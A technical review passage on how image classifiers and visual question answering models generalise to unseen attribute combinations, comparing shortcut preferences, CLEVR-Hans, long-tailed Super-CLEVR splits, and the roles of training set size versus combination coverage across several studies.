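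In these experiments, the network could use an attribute that predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen ran a test without one, using strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. Half of each string carried an easy signal, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires working out whether two digits differ. The hard signal matched the label 90% of the time. They varied the reliability of the easy signal and found that a small fully connected network already relied on it more than on the hard one when it matched the label only 80% of the time. So a network can rely more on an easier attribute even when a harder one predicts the training labels better. The harder attribute is also more reliable in the 2 by 2 example, where shape is right on all the images and colour on 90% of them, but a result on binary strings doesn't show how large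 the effect is for images.

The order of preference also depends on the images. Hermann and Lampinen point out that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape, whereas networks trained on their own rendered images favoured shape. Texture was the hardest of their three attributes to decode, even though they had drawn the textures so that a patch of at most 10 by 10 pixels was enough to tell them apart. Networks generally preferred colour in both studies, but both used a few clearly separated colours. An attribute shift test with ten similar hues might give a different result.

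*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used similar coloured and textured shapes, with simpler textures and no random rotation. It added scenes with several objects, where the attribute to learn is a relation between them, and reports that a network's representation is also biased by the order in which it learns attributes and by their position. The (n,k) design that Uselis and colleagues introduced in 2025 can reduce the ambiguity between attributes. At k = 1 each colour would occur with only one shape, so the two attributes would coincide. At k = 2 each colour occurs equally often with two shapes, so a rule that infers shape from colour is right on only half of the training images. The labels are then strong evidence against that rule, even though half or more of the shapes that could occur with each colour may still be missing.

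### Hidden regularities in CLEVR scenes

The experiments so far used single objects. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a test with several objects per scene, using the CLEVR renderer. They named it CLEVR-Hans after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to its questioner's body language. The task is plain classification, and a class is defined by the objects that must be present. The smaller version has three classes:

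| Class | Objects that define it | Extra regularity in training | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube and large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the cube's colour is random |
| 2 | small metal cube and small sphere | the small sphere is always metal | the sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | none | as in training |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The validation images contain the same regularities as the training images, so accuracy on them is in-distribution accuracy. A larger version has seven classes, four of which have an extra regularity. Some of its rules depend on where objects are.

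Stammer and colleagues tested a ResNet-based convolutional network and a two-stage model. The first stage of that model, which they had pretrained on ordinary CLEVR scenes, turns the image into a list of objects with their attributes. The second stage predicts the class from the list. These are the scores from 2020, averaged over classes:

| Model | Version | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap (points) |
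|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 3 classes | 99.55% | 70.34% | 29.2 |
| Convolutional network | 7 classes | 96.09% | 84.50% | 11.6 |
| Two-stage model | 3 classes | 98.55% | 81.71% | 16.8 |
| Two-stage model | 7 classes | 96.88% | 90.97% | 5.9 |

In the three-class version, most of the convolutional network's errors came from the grey cube and few from the metal sphere. This agrees with the bias towards colour in the simpler experiments, but the test also penalises reliance on the cube's colour more than reliance on the sphere's material. If all eight CLEVR colours are equally likely in the test, and metal and rubber are equally common, a network that recognises class 1 only when the cube is grey classifies one in eight class 1 images correctly, while a network that recognises class 2 only when the sphere is metal classifies half of class 2 correctly.

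It is debatable whether a network that uses grey to identify class 1 has made a mistake. In the CLEVR-Hans training set, the large cube of class 1 is always grey and the large sphere of class 3 is always blue. The designers intended blue as part of the rule and grey as an accident, but nothing in the images or labels distinguishes the two cases. A person who saw only the training set might well include grey in the definition of class 1. A low score on CLEVR-Hans therefore shows that the network's rule includes colour, but not that the network failed to use evidence against colour, because the training set contains no such evidence for these classes.

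The missing information has to come from outside the images, and Stammer and colleagues tested a way to supply it. They added a term to the two-stage model's loss that penalises the model for relying on the wrong attributes. When they gave it the true class rules, its shifted accuracy in the three-class version rose from 81.71% to 91.31%. They also tried a single general instruction, never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on class 1, the class with the grey cube, rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Since the classes are equally large, the average of the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

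For the convolutional network, they could only mark the regions of the image that mattered. This raised the seven-class result to 89.26% but barely changed the three-class result (70.77%). Marking a region can't separate a cube's shape from its colour, since both occupy the same pixels.

### How many exceptions are enough

In the training sets that Wiles and colleagues used in 2021, N is the number of uncorrelated or rare-value images, which are the exceptions a network can learn from. Their baseline on the simpler datasets was a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained with weighted resampling. Because resampling corrects the proportions wherever a weight exists, changing N changes how many different images are available to resample.

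When N is small, few images break the pattern. With three shapes and three colours, six of the nine cells break it. If N = 10 and the images fall into the nine cells at random, on average only six or seven images break the pattern and about two of the six cells stay empty. If training then samples the filled cells equally, more than half of all draws come from those six or seven images. The network can easily memorise them, and they show hardly any of the positions, sizes and rotations that a red square can have. With N = 1,000, each of the six cells gets about 111 images, so a rule based on colour fails on far more images.

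For rare values, the same N is also not always comparable across datasets, because Wiles and colleagues make a larger share of the colours rare in some than in others. The table shows this for N = 0, where the rare colours are absent from training. The last column extends the earlier 78% example to the other scene sets, again assuming a classifier that is perfect on familiar colours and guesses on the rest.

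| Scene set | Shapes to predict | Colours absent from training | Share of the uniform test | Score with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 3 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 78% |
| MPI3D | 6 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 44% |
| Shapes3D | 4 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 40% |

An accuracy of 75% under distribution shift would be poor on dSprites but good on Shapes3D. This difference matters when interpreting the results of Wiles and colleagues, who compared 19 methods on the same splits.

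The choice of label can matter more than N. In the dSprites experiments mentioned earlier, the methods that Wiles and colleagues tested differed in how well they generalised when shape was the label and one colour was missing. When colour was the label and some shapes were missing, all of the methods had almost perfect accuracy on the unseen shapes.

One possible reason is how computers store colour. An image has red, green and blue channels, and Wiles and colleagues leave blue objects out of the training set. If the objects have pure colours on a black background, the blue channel is zero in every training image, so the images provide no signal for adjusting the parameters that read it. At test time, the outline of a blue heart reaches the network only through those untrained parameters. When the network instead has to predict the colour of an unfamiliar shape, it only needs to detect which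 channel is active, and an unfamiliar shape activates the same channel as a familiar one.

The swap also limits what we can conclude from a single good result. A benchmark with colour as the label could make any of these methods look robust to unseen values. Scimeca and colleagues estimated that colour needed the fewest parameters of any attribute, and that shape needed about fifteen times as many.

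### Long-tailed attributes in question answering

In the splits above, an attribute value is either common or rare. Outside the laboratory, frequencies often fall off gradually, with a few very common values and a long tail of uncommon ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, built such distributions for question answering. They replaced CLEVR's cubes and spheres with 21 vehicle models from five categories, such as cars and aeroplanes, and controlled how often each shape, colour and material occurs. The probability of the i-th value is proportional to

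d_i = a^(−i)

With a = 1 all values are equally common. Li and colleagues used a = 1.3 for a slightly unbalanced training set and a = 2 for a long-tailed one. For the eight colours, this gives the following shares:

| Training set | Most common colour | Least common colour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (a = 1) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1 |
| Slightly unbalanced (a = 1.3) | 26% | 4% | 6 |
| Long-tailed (a = 2) | 50% | 0.4% | 128 |

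The distribution of sizes stays fixed, because small objects are harder to recognise and changing their number would change how difficult the images are. Of three additional test sets, one contains only the frequent attribute values, one contains only the rare values, and one reverses the long-tailed distribution.

The formula skews the distribution much more when an attribute has many values. If it is applied to all 21 vehicle models at a = 2, the most common model is about a million times as frequent as the rarest. Each training set has 20,000 images with three to ten objects each, or at most 200,000 objects in total. The four rarest models would each appear less than once on average, so a test meant to measure performance on rare values would instead measure it on unseen ones.

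In question answering, unlike classification with one fixed label, the same attribute can be the label for one question and a nuisance for another. Colour is the label when the question is what colour the bus is, but a nuisance attribute when the question is how many buses there are. Suppose a model trained on the long-tailed set always answers colour questions with the most common colour in that set. If the questions are about randomly chosen objects, it would be right about half the time on the long-tailed distribution and about 0.4% of the time on the reversed one. A drop in accuracy between these tests can come from poor recognition of rare colours, from guessing the usual answer, or from both.

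Li and colleagues also built training sets in which vehicle and colour are correlated, using a table that sets the probability of each of the eight colours for each of the 21 models. In one version, similar vehicles such as trucks and sedans have different colour distributions. In another, all vehicles in a category share a colour distribution, which differs only between categories. Colour is a more useful shortcut in the first version because it helps distinguish vehicles whose shapes are hard to tell apart.

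In 2022 tests, all four existing models were sensitive to the shifts in the benchmark, to different degrees. NSVQA was the most robust design for changes in how often attribute values occur. It first lists the objects in the image with their attributes, then runs a small program, derived from the question, on that list. Rare colours can still cause errors in the list, but they don't affect the program, since counting yellow buses takes the same steps as counting grey ones.

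## The effect of training set size

The obvious way to give a classifier more examples of a rare attribute value is to enlarge the training set. If the least common colour makes up 0.4% of the objects in a long-tailed set, ten times as many images will contain about ten times as many objects of that colour, though its proportion will stay about the same.

Additional training images can show attribute combinations that were common, rare or missing in the original training set. Suppose a combination has probability p and researchers draw m training images independently. On average, mp of the images show the combination, and the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^m. The table gives both numbers for two training set sizes.

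| Probability of the combination | Expected in 1,000 images | Chance that it is missing | Expected in 100,000 images | Chance that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.004% | 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 37% | 100 | almost 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Enlarging the training set adds examples of rare attribute combinations but not of those with zero probability in the training distribution. A combination with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 images and about 100 times in 100,000.

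Training set size and coverage of attribute combinations are harder to separate in photographs from the web than in rendered scenes with a designed split. Most combinations that can exist have some small probability of appearing in a web photograph, so a larger collection usually has higher coverage too. Suppose there are 100 combinations, of which 20 have a probability of 0.001 each and the other 80 share the rest equally. A sample of 1,000 images will miss about seven of the rare ones, while a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain all 100. If a classifier does better after training on the larger sample, the improvement could come from the number of images or from the seven additional combinations. In a designed split, the missing combinations have a probability of exactly zero, so size and coverage can vary separately.

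### Rare combinations and the total size

More training images from the same distribution can help against a spurious correlation if the distribution includes exceptions to that correlation. In the earlier example with two shapes and two colours, 10% of the images are exceptions, so increasing the training set from 1,000 images to 100,000 raises the number of exceptions from 100 to 10,000. Colour is still just as useful a shortcut, but the exceptions are much harder to memorise.

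Wiles and colleagues included the total number of training images, T, as a separate condition in their 2021 comparison of 19 methods. T counts every image sampled from the training distribution, while N counts only the exceptions or rare-value images. When T was small, hand-designed augmentation, which alters training images by rules such as random recolouring, performed poorly. Pretraining on ImageNet still helped, as did learned augmentation, in which a second network changes an image's nuisance attribute.

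These results show little about how training set size affects an ordinary classifier. Wiles and colleagues report them as percentage changes relative to a baseline ResNet, averaged over six datasets, including one of tissue slides and one of wildlife photographs. Readers can use these averages to rank the methods, but not to tell how much accuracy the baseline loses when T falls or whether its generalisation gap widens.

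### More images or more combinations

The (n,k) design makes explicit the choice between adding images and adding combinations. With ten shapes, ten colours, k = 2 and 30,000 training images, the training set has 20 combinations with 1,500 images each. Its designers could quadruple the number of images, or raise k to 8 and keep the total at 30,000.

| Training set | Images | Combinations | Images per combination | Missing combinations | Training accuracy when inferring shape from colour |
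|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 30,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 80 | 50% |
| k = 2, four times the images | 120,000 | 20 | 6,000 | 80 | 50% |
| k = 8 | 30,000 | 80 | 375 | 20 | 12.5% |

Quadrupling the number of images adds more positions and orientations of the 20 familiar combinations, but colour still predicts shape as well as before. Raising k to 8 cuts the images per combination to a quarter and makes colour almost useless for predicting shape, since random guessing is already right 10% of the time.

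To compare the two options fairly, both classifiers must be tested on the same combinations. The usual test uses all the missing combinations, of which there are 80 at k = 2 and 20 at k = 8. Because of how the design selects its cells, the 20 combinations missing at k = 8 are also missing at k = 2, so the designers could test both classifiers on those 20.

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues tested whether more images of the same combinations help. They trained ResNet-50 from random starting parameters with n = 3 and k = 1. They used 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images for Shapes3D and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in different colours, and up to 120,000 for dSprites and FSprites, their own set of irregular shapes. They left out PUG, which shows photorealistic animals against various backgrounds, because three combinations would have contained too few distinct images.

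Accuracy on the unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below in-distribution accuracy in all four datasets, even with four times as many images. Uselis and colleagues conclude that adding more data from the same distribution is not enough.

Some of the images added in this experiment may have been repeats. Uselis and colleagues report 30,000 distinct images available for Shapes3D. Elsewhere they use scale and object hue as its two attributes, and the stored grid has 6,000 images for each pair of these values, or 18,000 for three pairs. For dSprites they use the scale and orientation of a heart, so only its position can vary, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 images per pair, or 3,072 for three. Unless they rendered additional variants, a training set of 120,000 would contain each of these images about 39 times. This limit need not apply to FSprites, because they generate its images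 themselves.

The choice of k = 1 is a more basic problem. Each shape is then always paired with its own colour, so the training images don't determine the correct label for a new combination, as in the earlier examples. We can also work out how well to expect a network to do. The network has one output for shape and one for colour. If we number the three shapes and three colours so that each shape has the same number as its colour, the correct number is the same for both outputs on every training image.

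When the classifier is then given an image of shape 1 in colour 2, each output is one number, which can match the shape or the colour but not both. The training labels give no reason to tie the shape output to shape and the colour output to colour rather than the reverse. The average accuracy of the two outputs over many training runs therefore can't be expected to exceed 50%. With in-distribution accuracy near 100%, the expected drop is at least 50 points for any number of images. Adding images in this experiment could therefore have raised accuracy to as much as 50%, but could not have eliminated the drop.

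The k = 1 result is therefore poor evidence about training sets whose labels separate the attributes. Uselis and colleagues report two results with larger k in their appendix. One uses MPI3D photographs with n = 3 and k = 2, so the two attributes no longer coincide. Training on more images again did not improve performance on the unseen combinations. This supports their conclusion better than the main experiment, although it covers only one dataset and a small grid.

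The other result comes from a vision transformer trained on FSprites with n = 14 and k = 13, which left out only 14 of the 196 combinations. It scored 66.0% on those 14 after training on 60,000 images and 57.3% after training on 120,000. Uselis and colleagues mark the larger run with a dagger that they don't explain, so the two runs may differ in more than training set size. By contrast, raising k from 4 to 8 on Colored MNIST, with the training set kept at 60,000 images, improved ResNet-50's score from 66.0% to 95.1%.

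### Size and coverage in question answering

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) varied both training set size and coverage over a much wider range. Its models answer questions about scenes with three to six objects, rather than assigning each image one fixed label.

Kapl and colleagues rendered scenes in three styles. CLEVRTex has geometric shapes and a few other objects, such as teapots, in materials like leather or rusty metal. Super-CLEVR has the vehicles from the long-tailed experiments described earlier, and MOVi-C has everyday items such as boots and toasters. A combination is a complete description of one object, such as a small leather cone. They reserved 20% of the possible combinations for testing and built three training sets for each style from the rest. The easy set contains 80% of all possible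 combinations, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%.

On Super-CLEVR these proportions made the test too easy, because the models did as well on unseen combinations as on familiar ones. Kapl and colleagues therefore reduced them to 10%, 5% and 1%. They suggest that many Super-CLEVR attributes matter little for answering the questions. These are the approximate numbers of combinations that result:

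| Scene set | Attributes (number of values) | Possible | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | shape (8), size (3), material (8) | 192 | 154 | 77 | 38 |
| Super-CLEVR | shape (21), size (2), material (2), colour (8), texture (4) | 2,688 | 269 | 134 | 27 |
| MOVi-C | shape (36), size (3) | 108 | 86 | 43 | 22 |

Each training set has 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image, or roughly 1.7 million questions in total. Because the sets are the same size, one with fewer combinations contains each one more often. If the scenes contain 4.5 objects on average, each CLEVRTex combination occurs about 1,200 times in the easy set and 4,700 times in the hard one.

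The levels also differ in how much a test object shares with the training objects. CLEVRTex has 64 pairs of shape and material, and 38 objects can cover at most 38 of them. After training at the hard level, some test objects therefore have a pair of attributes not seen in training, as well as an unseen full combination. CLEVRTex is a cleaner test of unseen combinations than MOVi-C, where 22 objects can cover at most 22 of the 36 shapes. Kapl and colleagues state that the individual properties of the test objects all occur in training, but on MOVi-C at this level that would require choosing the training objects to match.

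The models have two parts. An image encoder turns the scene into a list of vectors. An answering network, a transformer with two or five layers, takes these vectors and the encoded question and picks an answer from a fixed list. One of the encoders is DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabelled photographs and produces 256 vectors per image, one for each patch.

DINOSAURv2, the object-centric counterpart of DINOv2, compresses DINOv2's output into seven vectors called slots. Ideally, each slot describes one object or the background. Kapl and colleagues trained this compression separately on each of their scene sets, to reconstruct the original DINOv2 vectors from the slots. DINOSAURv2 therefore had a stage of training on rendered scenes that DINOv2 lacked.

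They also trained the answering network on two other kinds of input for comparison. An oracle receives the true attributes of all visible objects instead of an image. A question-only model receives no information about the scene, and scores between 41% and 49% on the unseen combinations because some answers are easy to guess. The next table shows the accuracy of the five-layer answering network after training on all 40,000 images. In each pair, the first number is in-distribution accuracy and the second is accuracy on unseen combinations.

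| Training set | DINOv2 | DINOSAURv2 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex easy | 90.9 / 85.4 | 87.6 / 82.5 | 99.7 / 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex medium | 93.4 / 70.3 | 89.9 / 73.3 | 99.7 / 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex hard | 92.9 / 55.4 | 90.2 / 55.5 | 99.6 / 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR easy | 76.2 / 68.1 | 73.5 / 64.6 | 95.8 / 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR medium | 79.0 / 63.0 | 77.9 / 60.8 | 97.0 / 91.6 |
| Super-CLEVR hard | 85.2 / 51.7 | 87.3 / 52.1 | 97.1 / 67.0 |
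| MOVi-C easy | 78.8 / 60.0 | 78.4 / 59.2 | 99.0 / 96.3 |
| MOVi-C medium | 82.2 / 56.0 | 81.1 / 55.6 | 98.9 / 84.2 |
| MOVi-C hard | 84.0 / 54.0 | 81.9 / 54.0 | 98.7 / 78.8 |

With the number of images held constant, DINOv2's gap on CLEVRTex grew from 5.5 points after easy training to 37.5 after hard training. Its out-of-distribution accuracy after hard training was 55.4%, only 14 points above the question-only model. In-distribution accuracy mostly rose with hard training, since a model with fewer combinations to learn has an easier task on familiar objects. Choosing a training set by in-distribution accuracy alone would have favoured the hard one on Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C.

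Recognising the objects is only part of the problem. The oracle never had to extract an attribute from pixels, yet after hard training on CLEVRTex it answered 99.6% of questions about familiar combinations correctly and only 76.2% of those about unseen ones. A possible reason is that the answering network treated each of the 38 familiar descriptions as a unit. It could, for example, have learned separately that a small leather cone and a large leather cube count as leather objects, without learning to read the material independently of the other attributes. Both methods give correct answers for familiar objects.

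The same oracle reached 99.2% after easy training with the same number of images, so a lack of images can't explain the difference between the two levels. Kapl and colleagues varied the number of images only for the models with an image encoder, so the oracle might improve with more scenes of the 38 familiar combinations.

### Results with fewer images

For these models, Kapl and colleagues trained on subsets that doubled in size from 1,024 to 32,768 images, and compared the results with those from the full 40,000. With up to about 8,000 MOVi-C images, both DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2 had trouble beating the question-only model, and which of the three levels the images came from made little difference. The number of images was the limiting factor in this range.

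Kapl and colleagues found that the number of attribute combinations in the training set mattered more as the set grew. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 images raised accuracy on unseen combinations more when the training set contained more combinations, and DINOSAURv2 gained the most. This difference emerged for every model and scene set, though at different training set sizes. With few combinations, accuracy could level off or even fall as they added images.

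In their most direct comparison, almost every model did at least as well after training on 16,384 easy images as after training on all 40,000 medium ones, which cover fewer combinations. On MOVi-C, again assuming 4.5 objects per scene, each combination occurs about 850 times in the smaller set and 4,200 times in the larger one. Doubling the number of combinations therefore made up for a fivefold cut in how often each one appeared.

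This is stronger evidence than the k = 1 experiment because the training sets contain many combinations, and it also shows a range in which training set size matters. The conclusion that the number of combinations matters more than the number of images holds only once there are enough images for the model to learn the task. The number needed depends on both the model and the scenes.

DINOSAURv2 needed fewer images than DINOv2. With the two-layer answering network, it did better on MOVi-C at every training set size and difficulty level. With five layers, DINOv2 overtook it only at the largest size, and only on the easy and medium training sets. The advantage of slots was largest on CLEVRTex with the two-layer network. After training on all 40,000 images from the easy, medium or hard set, DINOSAURv2 scored 76.5%, 71.2% and 55.6% respectively, while DINOv2 scored 69.5%, 58.8% and 50.0%. Kapl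 and colleagues found the same pattern with SigLIP2, an encoder pretrained on images and text, and its object-centric counterpart.

Some of this is due to a difference in computation, since processing 256 vectors takes about four times as much computation per training step as processing seven slots. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match DINOSAURv2's best result and finished 3.5 points higher after three times the computation, but it didn't catch up on the hard set.

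Kapl and colleagues added a trainable layer that reduces DINOv2's output to seven vectors, but this version scored below DINOSAURv2 on all three CLEVRTex levels, so a short list of vectors was not enough by itself to produce the advantage. Raising the number of slots from seven to eleven brought DINOSAURv2 with the five-layer network to 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, slightly above DINOv2 at every level. The gain on the hard set was only 1.3 points, so slots reduce the need for training images more than the need for combinations.

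Two further checks support the focus on combinations. Answering networks with 10 or 15 layers did no better than the five-layer one on unseen combinations, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the drop. Changing the MOVi-C backgrounds to ones absent from training hardly affected accuracy. After hard training, DINOv2 scored 54.3% with new backgrounds and 54.0% with familiar ones.

### Evidence that larger training sets help

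In other experiments, accuracy on shifted data rose steadily with the number of training images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a different distribution. For many pairs, a model's accuracy on the first test set predicted its accuracy on the second almost perfectly.

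One of their experiments varied the number of training images. They trained neural networks and simpler classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each subset containing between 1% and 80% of its training images. They tested each model on CIFAR-10's own test set and on CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made by closely following the original procedure. Training on more images improved accuracy on both. In a plot of one accuracy against the other, the models all lay close to the same line, which explained about 99% of the variation.

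Miller and colleagues found the same effect of size for satellite images and rendered household objects, among others. The household objects come from the YCB-Objects set, and the models had to estimate the position and orientation of each one. The shifted test images had altered lighting and textures. A line fitted to 39 models explained 97.5% of the variation.

The relation is a straight line only after rescaling the accuracies. Miller and colleagues use Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They explain the line with a simplified model in which the label y is either −1 or 1 and an image is a vector x of d numbers. In the training distribution, x is yμ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, so the two classes form clouds around μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x.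 Its accuracy is

acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

The fraction measures how far apart the classifier places the two classes, relative to the noise. The shift replaces μ by αμ + βΔ and σ by γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Dropping that term leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. With the slope of 0.7 that Miller and colleagues use in a simulation, in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% correspond to shifted accuracies of about 72%, 87% and 95%. More training images bring θ closer to the direction of μ, which raises both accuracies.

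The argument requires Δ to be independent of θ. An attribute shift may break this condition because its designers choose which regularity to remove, and the classifier may have learned to rely on that regularity. For example, when every shape has its own colour, the colour rule and the outline rule from the first section have the same in-distribution accuracy but different shifted accuracies, so no single line can fit both. Miller and colleagues similarly note that the relation between the two accuracies can be far from linear when an adversary designs the shift with knowledge of the models.

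Some real datasets show no clear linear relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, where a classifier must detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the shifted data. Adding Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relation. Higher in-distribution accuracy therefore does not guarantee higher accuracy under every shift.

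### How the results fit together

The studies seem to conflict largely because they changed different things. Miller and colleagues took random subsets of one training set, so the probabilities of all combinations stayed the same while the models became more accurate. Kapl and colleagues found a similar regularity among models trained on the same combinations. Within each of their nine training sets, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on unseen combinations had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 across the encoders and answering networks.

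The relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on unseen combinations differed between training sets. On CLEVRTex, DINOv2 had almost the same in-distribution accuracy after medium training (93.4%) as after hard training (92.9%), but its accuracy on unseen combinations was 70.3% after medium training and 55.4% after hard training. More training images can raise both accuracies together, following the relation for that training distribution, while more attribute combinations in training can raise accuracy on unseen combinations even if in-distribution accuracy stays the same.

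The effect of adding training images also depends on how much a model still has to learn about the familiar images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, models trained on the smallest subsets had low accuracy on both tests, so more images could help a lot. Kapl and colleagues' models were in a similar position when trained on fewer than 8,000 images. The ResNet-50 of Uselis and colleagues already had almost perfect in-distribution accuracy, so it could learn little more from extra images about the combinations it was trained on.

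Studies of pretraining are harder to interpret because they rarely change the number of images alone. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that larger pretraining sets and larger models made image classifiers more robust to changes in the test images. They also made SI-Score, a synthetic test set of objects pasted onto backgrounds at varying sizes, positions and rotations. SI-Score is closer to a test of attribute shift than most photograph collections are, though pasting can leave visual traces that the training photographs lack.

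Their result is consistent with the calculation for rare combinations, since a larger photograph collection probably contains more chairs near the edge of the picture and more cups at unusual angles, including some pairings that a smaller collection misses. The improvement is real, but the result doesn't show how much of it came from having more images and how much from higher coverage. Performance with later encoders still depends on the coverage of the task's own training set. With SigLIP2 and the five-layer answering network, Kapl and colleagues measured 88.0% accuracy on unseen CLEVRTex combinations after easy training and 58.4% after hard training, both with 40,000 images.

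## The effect of training set diversity

Uselis and colleagues found that adding images of the same three combinations didn't close the gap. In their other experiments from 2025, they changed which combinations the training images showed. In the simplest case, the grid with n = 3 and k = 2, the training set contains six of the nine combinations.

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached almost 100% in-distribution accuracy on every dataset but did much worse on the unseen combinations. The drop varied widely between attributes. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell only a little, from 3 points for orientation in FSprites to 17 points for object hue in Shapes3D, but digit accuracy on Colored MNIST fell by about 78 points. On the MPI3D photographs, the attribute the network got wrong was object shape. Uselis and colleagues give the range of the drops as 27 to 95 points in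 one passage and 60 to 80 in another.

A drop of 78 points leaves digit accuracy at about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A classifier could score this low if it identified the colour and then chose between the two digits that appeared in that colour during training. For example, if one colour appeared only with digits 0 and 2, the classifier would only need to distinguish 0 from 2 in images of that colour. This rule gives the right digit for every training image but the wrong one for every unseen combination, because the correct digit is never one of the two options. The classifier would still identify the colour correctly, so only digit accuracy would fall.

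A larger k makes rules of this kind more complex. A network that treats every combination as a separate pattern has nk patterns to learn, while one that handles the two attributes separately has 2n values to learn. With n = 3 and k = 2, both numbers are 6, but with n = 10 and k = 9, they are 90 and 20. If training tends to produce simpler rules, as the experiments on attribute preference suggest, a larger k should make networks more likely to handle the attributes separately.

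### More values and more combinations

Uselis and colleagues increased diversity in two ways. In one experiment they raised n and set k = n − 1, so that each value was missing exactly one partner, and kept the size of the training set fixed. Accuracy on the unseen combinations improved as n grew. They attribute this to the larger number of values that the network had to tell apart, but several other quantities change along with n:

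| n | Training combinations | Unseen combinations | Coverage | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |

Coverage, the share of combinations in the training set, rises from 2/3 to 9/10 between n = 3 and n = 10, so this experiment alone can't show that the number of values itself affects accuracy. Uselis and colleagues give better evidence in the appendix, where they report accuracy over a range of n and k for Shapes3D, dSprites, FSprites and Colored MNIST. Accuracy increased with n at fixed k, even though coverage fell, so coverage can't be the only factor. The ratio of nk to 2n doesn't explain the gain either, since it depends only on k.

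Their other experiment raised k and kept n fixed, which makes it a cleaner comparison. The Colored MNIST result given earlier is one such comparison. With the same number of images, ResNet-50 improved from 66.0% at k = 4 to 95.1% at k = 8, and a vision transformer improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. The test also changed, from 60 unseen combinations to 20 of those 60, so the improvement could have come from those 20 being easier. For that to explain all of ResNet-50's improvement, it would need to have scored 95.1% on those 20 at k = 4 and an average of about 51% on the other 40. The design treats all values alike, which gives no reason to expect such a gap.

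High coverage does not guarantee high accuracy. When the FSprites training set paired each attribute value with 13 of its 14 possible partners, ResNet-50 scored 80.1% on the remaining combinations.

### Held-out pairs in question answering

Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* whether the type of missing combination matters. They built CLEVR-HOPE, a question-answering dataset with 29 versions. Each version leaves one pair of attribute values, such as "rubber cylinder", out of both the training images and the training questions. Leaving the pair out of the questions prevents a model from learning about rubber cylinders from text.

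Each version has about 560,000 training questions on 62,000 images. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained models on subsets of 25,000, 200,000 and 560,000 questions, using the same number of training steps each time. Their main model was LXMERT, a transformer that combines text with the output of an object detector. They used a pretrained copy and a randomly initialised one, though the detector was pretrained in both.

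They call the number of possible combinations for the two attribute types the attribute diversity. CLEVR has two sizes and two materials, so it is 4 for a pair such as "large rubber". It is 24 for "cyan cylinder", since there are eight colours and three shapes. Averaging their 2023 results for the pretrained LXMERT over the pairs of each type gives these generalisation gaps, in percentage points, on questions about scenes with several objects:

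| Type of missing pair | Possible combinations | Coverage | 25,000 questions | 200,000 questions | 560,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and material | 4 | 75% | 6.4 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| Shape with size or material | 6 | 83% | 2.7 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Colour with size or material | 16 | 94% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Colour and shape | 24 | 96% | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A few training runs failed outright, which probably makes some of these averages too small, but the order is the same in every column. Across all 29 pairs, the gap levelled off at 5 to 6 points.

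More training data improved accuracy but widened the gap between familiar pairs of size and material and those missing from training. Accuracy on the missing pairs rose from about 58% with 25,000 questions to 83% with 200,000 and 85% with 560,000, but accuracy on familiar pairs rose even faster, to almost 98%.

The failures also persisted with simple scenes and questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues added a test with one object per image and questions such as whether any rubber cylinders are visible. The average gap on this test levelled off at 6 to 8 points.

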